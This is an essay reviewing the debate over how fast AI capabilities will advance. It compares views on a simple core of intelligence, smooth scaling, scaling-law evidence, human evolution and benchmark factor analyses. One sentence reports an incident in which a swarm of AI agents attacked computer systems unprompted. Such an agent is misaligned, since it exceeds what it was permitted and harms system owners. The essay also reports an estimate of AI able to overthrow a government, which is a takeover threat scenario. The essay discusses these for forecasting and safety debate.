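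After AlphaGo, Hanson compared firms with nations on Overcoming Bias. He argued that one small, secretive team can sometimes improve a firm's product a lot with a single idea, while a nation grows more steadily because it combines the work of many teams that share what they learn. An AI that could do nearly every mental task in an economy would have the breadth of a nation, but a Go program has only the breadth of an ordinary product, so he did not think AlphaGo was much evidence about AGI. He said he would change his mind if data on software innovations showed a group of AI programs with unusually large and general gains.

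### How Hanson's predictions have fared

People who have gone back to the 2008 debate disagree about who did better. Hanson's clearest mistake was thinking that Cyc was promising. Cyc was Lenat's next project, in which people entered facts about the world by hand for a program to reason with. Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance, and it is now far behind systems that learn from text. By 2011 Hanson had already conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. His bet on simulated brains looks wrong too.

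Hanson was better at predicting how the field would develop. In 2008 AI researchers used so many incompatible designs that Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to itself to stay with that AI, helping it pull away from the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other technologies, and improvements to spread. Most leading systems are now Transformers, and a better way of building one can help with language, speech and images. Moving knowledge between finished networks is harder. Researchers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if both started from the same partly trained network.

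The evidence on hardware also supports Hanson. In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a person's, and that perhaps even one from 1996 could. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than computation. But AlexNet succeeded largely because its designers ran a fairly old kind of network on graphics cards, and computation was central to most of the progress that followed. The right program might still have made a 2008 desktop sufficient, and Byrnes still expects something close to that. But anyone who relied on Yudkowsky's estimate would have been very surprised by the next fifteen years.

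The evidence about content is mixed. Language models train on a great deal of accumulated content, a large share of everything people have written. But AlphaGo's successor learned only by playing against itself and beat the versions that had studied human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content.

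Yudkowsky's best point is about generality. Hanson expected broad ability to require a lot of separate work on different skills, but models with one fairly simple architecture have learned to translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for something like this in 2008, but he made no clear prediction of it in the debate. He did predict that AI was only about ten insights away from human level, though it is hard to say whether he was right because people count insights differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways. But GPT-4 also used far more computation, and developers often find later that they can drop many of the small tricks in a system's first version.

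Hanson was right that a capable AI would need a great deal of knowledge, but he expected that gathering it would take many teams a long time. Language models get much of it by training on text that already exists. This weakens his reason for expecting gradual progress, since a team with a better architecture could train on the same text.

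## Two further views: one recipe that scales smoothly, and no general core at all

Language models have a fairly simple design, as Yudkowsky would expect of a general intelligence, but they have improved one generation at a time, as Christiano would expect. A simple core does not have to produce a sudden jump, which leaves room for two more positions. Defenders of the *smooth-scaling view* think that researchers already have the core, a recipe of large neural networks and large amounts of data and computation, and that ability grows steadily as developers increase all three. Defenders of the *no-core view* think there is no core, because "general intelligence" is only a name for many separate abilities that suit different tasks.

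### A recipe that researchers already have

The usual historical argument for smooth scaling comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of it can improve a program mainly by building in human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. But soon after a typical project ends, the same money buys far more computation. Suppose the rules of thumb improve a program as much as ten times the computation would, but the resulting program cannot make good use of extra computation. If the price halves every two years, a rival with the same budget that relies on computation alone will catch up in less than seven years.

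Sutton also thought that the contents of a mind, such as its ideas about space and objects, are far too complex for researchers to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find such content. Someone can therefore accept Hanson's point that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge and still think the recipe for acquiring it is short.

Sutton's argument is about which methods win, and those methods could still improve in jumps. The evidence that they improve smoothly comes mostly from *scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training networks with different amounts of computation. In the usual form, pretraining loss is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computation and *a* is a small positive number. If *a* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%, no matter where on the curve it starts.

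Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was among the first to document these laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) extended the claim from loss to skills, writing that as developers add computation and training tasks, their systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill" that developers can measure. He says that public opinion swings every few months between the belief that progress has hit a wall and excitement about a breakthrough, while ability rises smoothly. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) predicted that another year or two of the same would probably be enough for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects this system to be similar in form to today's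 language models, so it would differ from them mainly in degree.

Christiano, who gives more weight to new ideas, also thinks today's trajectory could lead there very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in November 2026, reported his estimate of a one in three chance that within a year somebody could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that apart from the timing, this is close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano also wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would slow them very little if progress came almost entirely from more computation.

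### One number for many abilities

The most useful recent evidence for the smooth-scaling view is OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pachocki thinks modern AI only looks like a collection of techniques for particular skills. In his view, most of the techniques draw out abilities that a network already acquired by learning to predict an enormous amount of data.

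OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, and the differences between them look small. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the piece of text that came next a geometric average probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, which led to the reasoning models that followed. At a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to solve one open problem in mathematics after another.

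Pachocki says nobody could be sure in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. So a forecaster who extends the curve can say how well the next network will predict code, but not whether it will be able to break into a bank. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, where the average probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a level of loss, among other measurements, that none of them will pass until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

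Someone who believes in thresholds could cite the same figures. The loss fell only modestly, yet many people at OpenAI then saw answers to questions they had long thought about appear in a single chat thread. Pachocki himself thinks a similar flood of answers could reach pretraining research as soon as 2027.

The loss hasn't fallen smoothly over time, either. Mowshowitz points out that it was about the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better. OpenAI's systems improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, which the loss doesn't measure. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026), an outside researcher, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve. A defender of smooth scaling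 can answer that overall ability kept rising because developers always had something else to increase. But then the smoothness comes from developers having several ways to improve their systems and switching when one stalls, which is much of what Christiano believes.

The companies also disagree about why progress sped up. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only in smaller part to AI doing the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI in general had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If Amodei is right, ability might still follow smoothly from the inputs, but the inputs would no longer grow at their old rate. A trend plotted against computation could then still hold, but one plotted against time would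 not.

### As many intelligences as goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that AI is progressing towards a single general intelligence. In 2022 he debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. In the exchange, which Aaronson published on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, while Pinker thought the concept was meaningless.

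Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic is clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose on purpose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college ones. Somebody has to supply the goal from outside, and no physical system can foresee everything that will happen in its environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The best self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be a good babysitter. He therefore expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a "wonder algorithm".

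Aaronson answered with an example instead of a definition: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. With equally fast versions of other geniuses, and thousands of copies of each, the original humans would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the results. A computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain, so Aaronson considered such an AI possible, which leaves the engineering question of whether anyone can build it.

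Pinker was not impressed by the speed. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number, searching a thousand times faster gets only about ten units further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Thinking faster also doesn't make experiments run faster. Aaronson replied that he had already assumed Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories and had added the speed afterwards, which answers the objection about searching. Experiments would still cause delays, but they would delay human physicists too, who would still think a thousand times more slowly.

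One of Aaronson's friends pointed out that Pinker accepts *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from scores on intelligence tests. If *g* is real in people, perhaps an AI could have more of it. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which Aaronson published the next month, Pinker replied by comparing *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, so the rating means something, but it doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can design a supervehicle by extending it. Aaronson's best reply, in the comments, was that a 19th-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one machine to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations. Yet one machine now does all of these things, because they are all computation.

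Pinker's argument about definitions still holds, but the gadgets haven't been as separate as he expected. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show what it could do. People now use its successors for both, and the same models write computer programs and prove theorems. Many of their abilities have improved together as a single loss fell. Self-driving cars fit his view much better, since he said their successes had come from engineering aimed at driving itself.

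### Services instead of a mind

The no-core view is compatible with powerful AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a future in which people have superintelligent help with nearly everything and nobody has built a general mind. He thinks of AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a document or designing a part. Developing new services is itself a service, and AI can gradually take it over. Each improvement in the tools speeds up the next, but the improvements are spread over many systems and the people who run them, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. He also saw no compelling value in building one agent that does everything, since customers want the services.

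If Drexler is right, recursive self-improvement could be both fast and continuous, and general intelligence would not arrive on any particular day. A defender of the simple-core view would object that if one system can develop new services for any task, it looks very much like the core. Drexler answers that many specialised tools can share that work, as people in research and development already do. So far developers have tended to favour general models, which work as agents and write most of the code at major AI companies, although people still direct a lot of what they do.

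Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that there is no suitable scale of intelligence for the vertical axis of forecasters' exponential curves. They define intelligence much as Pinker does, and allow that a system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. But they think there is no correct list of goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. For any scoring formula, they argue, another is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

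This matters for continuity because the size of a jump depends on the weights. Suppose a new model raises the score in mathematics from 40 to 90 and the score in handling physical objects from 40 to 42. The overall score rises from 40 to 66 if the two count equally, but only to about 47 if mathematics counts for a tenth. Whether the change is a discontinuity therefore depends partly on how someone chose the weights.

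This problem matters less when a new system is better than the old one at every task. Every set of positive weights then ranks the new system higher, so "more capable" has a clear meaning even though "twice as capable" does not. Most generations of language models have come fairly close to this. Comparing AI with people is much harder, because each is better at many things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" for this reason, and expect it to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. New models can also be worse than their predecessors at some tasks. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted.

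Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an uneven AI is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. They say people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from human brains. Even if they are right, this may not matter very much. An AI that was better than people at research, persuasion and computer security would be just as dangerous even if it were still bad at folding laundry.

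### Fast abilities and slow institutions

A similar argument about AI's effects doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both changed nearly everything. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

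They also doubt that progress is fastest where it matters most. Many tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is a reason for caution about Amodei's "essentially every cognitive skill", since the skills people can measure are disproportionately those with checkable answers. But the result applies to the systems of 2026, and the group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

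Their argument about bottlenecks is strongest where an AI needs somebody's permission. Regulators can delay a drug that an AI designed in an afternoon, but an AI agent can attack a badly protected server without anyone's approval. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Yudkowsky also expects official obstacles to delay AI's economic effects, so such a delay would not show which of them is right.

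### The four views side by side

The table has no row for Kapoor and his colleagues because their claim is about AI's effects and could be true under any of the four views of ability. Few people fit one row perfectly. Pachocki, for instance, believes in a single recipe but still expects surprises from it.

| View | How many improvement paths? | What does sustained effort buy? | Can forecasters extend trends? | What would embarrass it most? |
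|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-core view | One that matters far more than the rest | Modest gains until somebody finds the core, then enormous ones | Only until that discovery, and nobody knows when it will come | AI overtakes people at nearly everything, including AI research, through a long series of modest steps |
| Many-improvements view | Very many, most of them small | A steady stream of gains, as long as many people are working on the problem | Yes in large, crowded fields, much less in neglected ones | A small team with a new idea gets many years ahead of the whole industry on something the industry was already trying to improve |
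| Smooth-scaling view | A few, mainly more computation, more data and better ways of using them | A predictable gain each time developers multiply the inputs | Yes, against the inputs; against the calendar only while the inputs keep growing at the old rate | Developers keep multiplying the inputs for years and ability stops improving |
| No-core view | Roughly as many as there are kinds of task | Gains in the abilities people work on, with limited benefit to others | One ability at a time, since there is no overall quantity to plot | One system becomes better than people at nearly every task, including many that nobody prepared it for |

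## Does general intelligence have a simple core?

The simple-core view and the smooth-scaling view both require general intelligence to have a simple core, and the no-core view requires it not to have one. The many-improvements view is compatible with either answer. Nobody can directly count the mechanisms in a mind, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it fits more than one view. Humans are the obvious place to start because they are the only minds that nearly everyone agrees are general.

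### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, a short time in evolution, and the two genomes still match at almost 99% of the letters that can be aligned. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. If humans gained so many abilities over chimpanzees at once, he reasoned, some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to produce them. Selection for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting other people produced brains that could also build a nuclear plant, with the help of later inventions but no further biological change. He concluded that some small changes to the design of a mind have enormous effects, and that AI developers could come across one too.

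If he is right, a small change separates something like a chimpanzee from something like a person. That doesn't show that general intelligence has a simple core, because a chimpanzee can already see, remember, plan and get along in a group, and the brain that does all this took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The last addition could be tiny even if everything it built on were very complicated. Byrnes's argument from the repeating units of the cortex covers much more of the brain, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

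Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* had already explained the gap differently. Designing technology, doing science and passing on knowledge hardly help an individual chimpanzee leave more offspring, so evolution was not selecting for these skills. Simple changes may have been available that would have made chimpanzees much better at them. Once selection began to favour these skills, progress looked sudden. Christiano expects similarly sudden progress in any quantity that nobody is optimising, in technology as well as in nature. But AI developers are constantly trying to make useful systems, so he expects progress in usefulness to be much smoother.

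Yudkowsky thought this explained why evolution found the step late but was no reason to doubt that the step existed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who commented on the debate, was not reassured either, and wrote that driving fast towards a cliff won't cushion the fall. In Yudkowsky's analogy for Christiano's idea, evolution came across a jet engine by accident, but an industry that sells speed would build propeller planes first. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, and called GPT-3 a paper aeroplane that biology could never have reached. But he didn't believe that propeller planes would transform the economy before somebody built a jet.

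### What the small change may have been

Much of the disagreement is about what humans gained over chimpanzees. Ngo argued in 2021 that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and the time between them too short, for a major change in the underlying algorithm. He thought humans gained bigger brains, some small adaptations of attention and motivation (infants' interest in language and imitation, for example), and a childhood among people who already know a lot. On this account, the gap opened mainly because culture began to accumulate. AI systems train on human culture from the beginning, so culture can't be a source of large gains for later systems.

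Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, made much the same point, calling the difference a step from zero to one that nobody can repeat. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope looked for an equivalent step in AI research and didn't find one. Developers do train each new model from scratch, which resembles a species without culture. But each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, reusing all the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest one, far less than culture gave people.

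Scientists who study human evolution have not settled the matter. Stout and Hecht (2017) described two kinds of explanation. In one, people became more intelligent as individuals and so could invent and master more. In the other, they became unusually good at copying each other accurately, so each generation kept what the last had learned. Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that genes and culture have driven human evolution together for over a million years. As know-how accumulated, a brain that was good at learning from others became more valuable. Such a long feedback loop is very different from a single lucky change, even if it looks sudden compared with the history of life.

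The evidence from brain anatomy is also ambiguous. Among primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size. Humans follow the same rule, so the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, which fits the smooth-scaling view. However, the University of Texas Medical Branch describes a comparison of human, chimpanzee and macaque brain scans that found important differences in wiring in the prefrontal cortex and, less expectedly, in the temporal cortex. If wiring matters more than size, enlarging a chimpanzee's brain would not produce a human one.

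Even if culture is the whole explanation, there may still have been a sudden jump. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo pointed to experiments suggesting that the value of culture rises very steeply with copying accuracy. Suppose each learner picks up a skill correctly with probability *p* and then teaches one other person. The skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) people on average, which is 10 people when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. The same formula applies to the neutrons in Fermi's pile. A slightly better memory could therefore have made culture much more useful quite abruptly, whatever evolution was selecting for.

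Ngo gave this a 40% chance of being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45% to Christiano's explanation, that evolution was not selecting for it, and 15% to the possibility that it is too complex for animals without near-human abilities in other areas. He also imagined breeding monkeys by always selecting those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect their progress to be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting another sudden rise. This thought experiment is a good way to ask whether the sudden rise was particular to the route evolution took or would happen on any route.

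Christiano's argument also depends on AI developers doing better than evolution. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. For example, researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the networks' limits. Developers also can't train directly for usefulness. They train on what they can measure and hope the skills carry over, so they may miss important abilities much as natural selection did. One commenter replied that developers don't need to be cleverer than evolution as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness, which evolution never did.

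A similar essay, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, points out that evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid rise in intelligence must mean that small changes can sometimes produce large gains. A deliberate search will probably find more of these changes than an undirected one. The essay counts human evolution as weak evidence for jumps, and Ngo also shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

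Tallinn raised two facts against this view. Humans stayed at about the same level for at least ten thousand generations after reaching the supposed edge, and AI took decades to pass through the range of human skill at board games. Neither would be expected if human intelligence were a narrow ledge above a cliff. Even AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky called the slow progress at board games the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff.

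### Why a short definition is not a short method

Mathematics offers another reason to expect a simple core, because general intelligence has at least one very short definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world. *V* is how well the agent does in that environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones.

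This answers part of Pinker's complaint that somebody has to choose the goals and environments, since Legg and Hutter include all of them and weight them by simplicity. But they measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, almost any agent can score near the top.

Hutter had also described the agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the best expected result. This is a complete recipe for general intelligence in a few lines. No computer can run it, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Hutter's reduced version considers only programs up to a certain length, but still has to try nearly all of them at every step.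 There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text.

Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Perfect play is easy to define as following every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the best. People have known this for generations, but there are far too many continuations to follow. Chess programs became strong gradually, through decades of work on which continuations to ignore and how to judge a position without finishing the game. Intelligence could require just as many shortcuts, or there could be one very good one, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't show which.

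People who doubt that general intelligence is possible often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. If every logically possible problem is equally likely, no method of learning does better than any other on average. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to guess the third. Across the eight possible sequences, each opening pair is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1, so any rule, such as repeating the second digit, is right for four of the eight.

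Most logically possible worlds are pure noise, but ours is full of patterns that continue, so a program that expects them to continue will be right far more than half the time. The theorems do show that a general mind needs built-in assumptions about the world, but they set no minimum number, so a simple core could consist of a few very good ones.

### Abilities that rise and fall together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence", *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews what psychologists have found since. To measure *g*, they usually look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In humans this sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Different sets of tests give nearly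 the same *g*, and it strongly predicts how people do at school and at work. A mechanism that every test relies on would produce these results.

Test scores can produce a general factor even if intelligence has no core, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 uncorrelated abilities. Each test uses 50 of them, drawn at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, a single factor will account for about 55% of the variance, which is in the middle of the range found in humans. That factor comes entirely from the overlap between the tests.

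Test scores of AI models show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) gave 12 tests to 591 models and found one factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence", since they found little sign that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. Earlier evidence for a single factor was less clear. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

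Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a broader set of tests, from science questions to operating a computer. One component accounts for about half the variance in scores, and the benchmarks that contribute substantially to it all have positive and fairly similar weights. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The correlation differed little between pairs of benchmarks that test the same kind of skill and pairs that don't.

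But newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Some of Epoch AI's data runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two the same way. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer then tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model lay above or below it. One factor still accounted for 77% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. So something besides release date makes some models better across the board, though 19 models is a small sample.

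Thomson's account can also reproduce this if each benchmark uses a random 71% of the abilities instead of half. That is plausible for language models, since every benchmark requires them to read a question and follow instructions.

Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But much of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. After the common factor is removed from five tests, a model's five remainders must roughly add up to zero, so a high one forces others to be low. The remainders therefore correlate at about −0.25 on average, regardless of what the tests measure. The pairs that still went together are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed close to difficult science questions, and school arithmetic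 stayed close to programming.

Controlling for release date doesn't control for spending either, since two models from the same month can differ enormously in size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 submissions to a public leaderboard for open models, many of them modified copies of the same few originals, and controlled for who had submitted each model and how they had adapted it. A general factor explained most of the variation shared across the six benchmarks, and it rose very reliably with the number of parameters. The differences that the general factor didn't explain were mostly unrelated to size. Skill at following instructions, beyond what the general factor predicted, depended almost entirely on later training. Broad factual knowledge was the main exception, improving with size even after accounting for the general factor.

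This is good evidence that making a model bigger improves many things together, but it doesn't show why. A larger network might have more of one underlying ability, or it might have room for more separate ones. Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single ability, and everything improves when they do. In the contingent world, each ability takes its own work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability, so the scores look about the same as in the deep world.

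Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component that is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and apparently this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Claude has since become extremely good at mathematics, but that is consistent with both worlds, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly.

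Forecasters would like to know whether we live in the contingent world or the deep one. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so progress would continue across the board for as long as they could afford it and slow if funding slowed. In the deep world, a single improvement could raise every ability, including ones developers had not paid to improve.

### Where strong models still fail

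A simple core should let an AI do well on tasks unlike those it was trained on, and correlated scores test for that only indirectly. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Well-known tests are also a biased sample, because people pay attention to the ones that leading models fail.

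One such test appeared in July 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. People get better with this kind of practice, but Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models did. In MirrorCode, another new test, AI systems worked alone for up to weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56%. A person who could rebuild much of a large program alone would also improve at a board game with practice.

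Ngo expected something like this in 2021. Programs that could do little else had already become very good at chess, Go and predicting protein shapes, and he thought AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still falling well short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky said his view allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the end of the world, but he thought designing molecular machines was a different kind of problem. AI has since solved a series of open problems in mathematics, so both can feel that events have gone roughly as they said.

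The result on learning from experience could mean that models lack a core of general intelligence, or that this is one more separate skill that developers haven't worked on enough. Future progress should be better evidence. If scores on EBR-bench rise gradually while developers work on memory, learning from experience will look like any other skill. If one change to a model suddenly lets it learn unfamiliar games, jobs and sciences from practice, that will be very strong evidence for a core.

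### Is generality all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis argues by analogy with programming languages that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Some languages can express every possible computation, and adding a single feature, such as an unrestricted loop, can be enough to turn a language that can't into one that can. Ruthenis believes human thought is universal in a similar sense. With enough paper, people can work with any system that mathematics can describe. They can also treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and reason about it by its own rules. Any mind that has to act in a world too big to model in full needs this skill, because it can't know in advance what kind of summary it will need next.

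On this account, language models have not yet crossed the line. If someone tells a model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, it will answer 2. Ruthenis attributes this to a ready-made procedure for equations, with a blank for the variable's name. On this view, models also have more abstract procedures with more blanks, up to general ones for doing mathematics or philosophy. Together these procedures cover almost anything people ask for, but only training can add a new one. EBR-bench tests something close to this claim, and so far the results don't contradict it.

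Ngo had argued against this kind of picture in the 2021 debate. He thought that to store more and more patterns, a network has to represent them abstractly and work out some parts from others, and that this would gradually turn into an understanding of the world. He admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's opinion before the GPT models. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's argument could be true even if today's architecture couldn't go deep enough.

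Rohin Shah agreed with Ruthenis that universality is a yes-or-no property but didn't expect a jump when AI acquired it. He thought the complexity and generality of what a network has learned could rise steadily until they were enough for universality, and that language models might already have passed that point. He also expected the ability to adapt and the tendency to pursue goals to grow gradually.

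Progress after crossing a sharp threshold can happen at almost any speed. Fermi's pile reached a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by small steps, and at first it produced hardly any power. Similarly, a home computer from the 1980s is universal in the same sense as a modern data centre, apart from its limited memory, but it can do far less in practice.

Ruthenis concedes that the general part of an AI might start out weak, with the older procedures making most decisions, just as people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. But he doubts this would give much warning, because experiments on such a system would mostly reveal how the older procedures work. And if developers discover how to produce generality when they already have enormous computers, the general part might grow from weak to superhuman within a single training run.

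In the comments on the essay, Ruthenis argued that universality would speed up AI progress. Before reaching it, an AI needs outside feedback, such as experiments, to learn an unfamiliar field. Afterwards, it could build on its own ideas without waiting for that feedback. Shah accepted that such a self-reinforcing loop could begin at a threshold, but he pointed out that many loops already exist, since AI helps researchers build better AI, and he saw no reason to expect the new one to be much stronger.

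Ruthenis answered that existing data probably contains many discoveries that people have missed. He gave the example of protein folding, where an AI found a better way to predict the shapes of proteins than people had devised by hand. But the AI learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out one at a time over about fifty years. A much faster mind would still need somebody to have collected the data, and few sciences have a collection like that one.

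## Do breakthroughs in different technologies come about in the same way?

Many people who forecast AI from the history of ships, bridges and explosives assume that a common process makes large sudden advances rare in every field. The past frequency of such advances would then be a starting estimate for AI, and their rarity a reason to expect steady progress, even if nobody knew why they were rare. But inventors in different fields may also use the same methods and components, in which case a better method could cause sudden advances in several fields at once.

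### Using a base rate without knowing the cause

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a broad class of cases, before considering the details of a particular one. In the 2021 debate, Shah and Bensinger disagreed about how much the base rate of sudden advances matters for AI.

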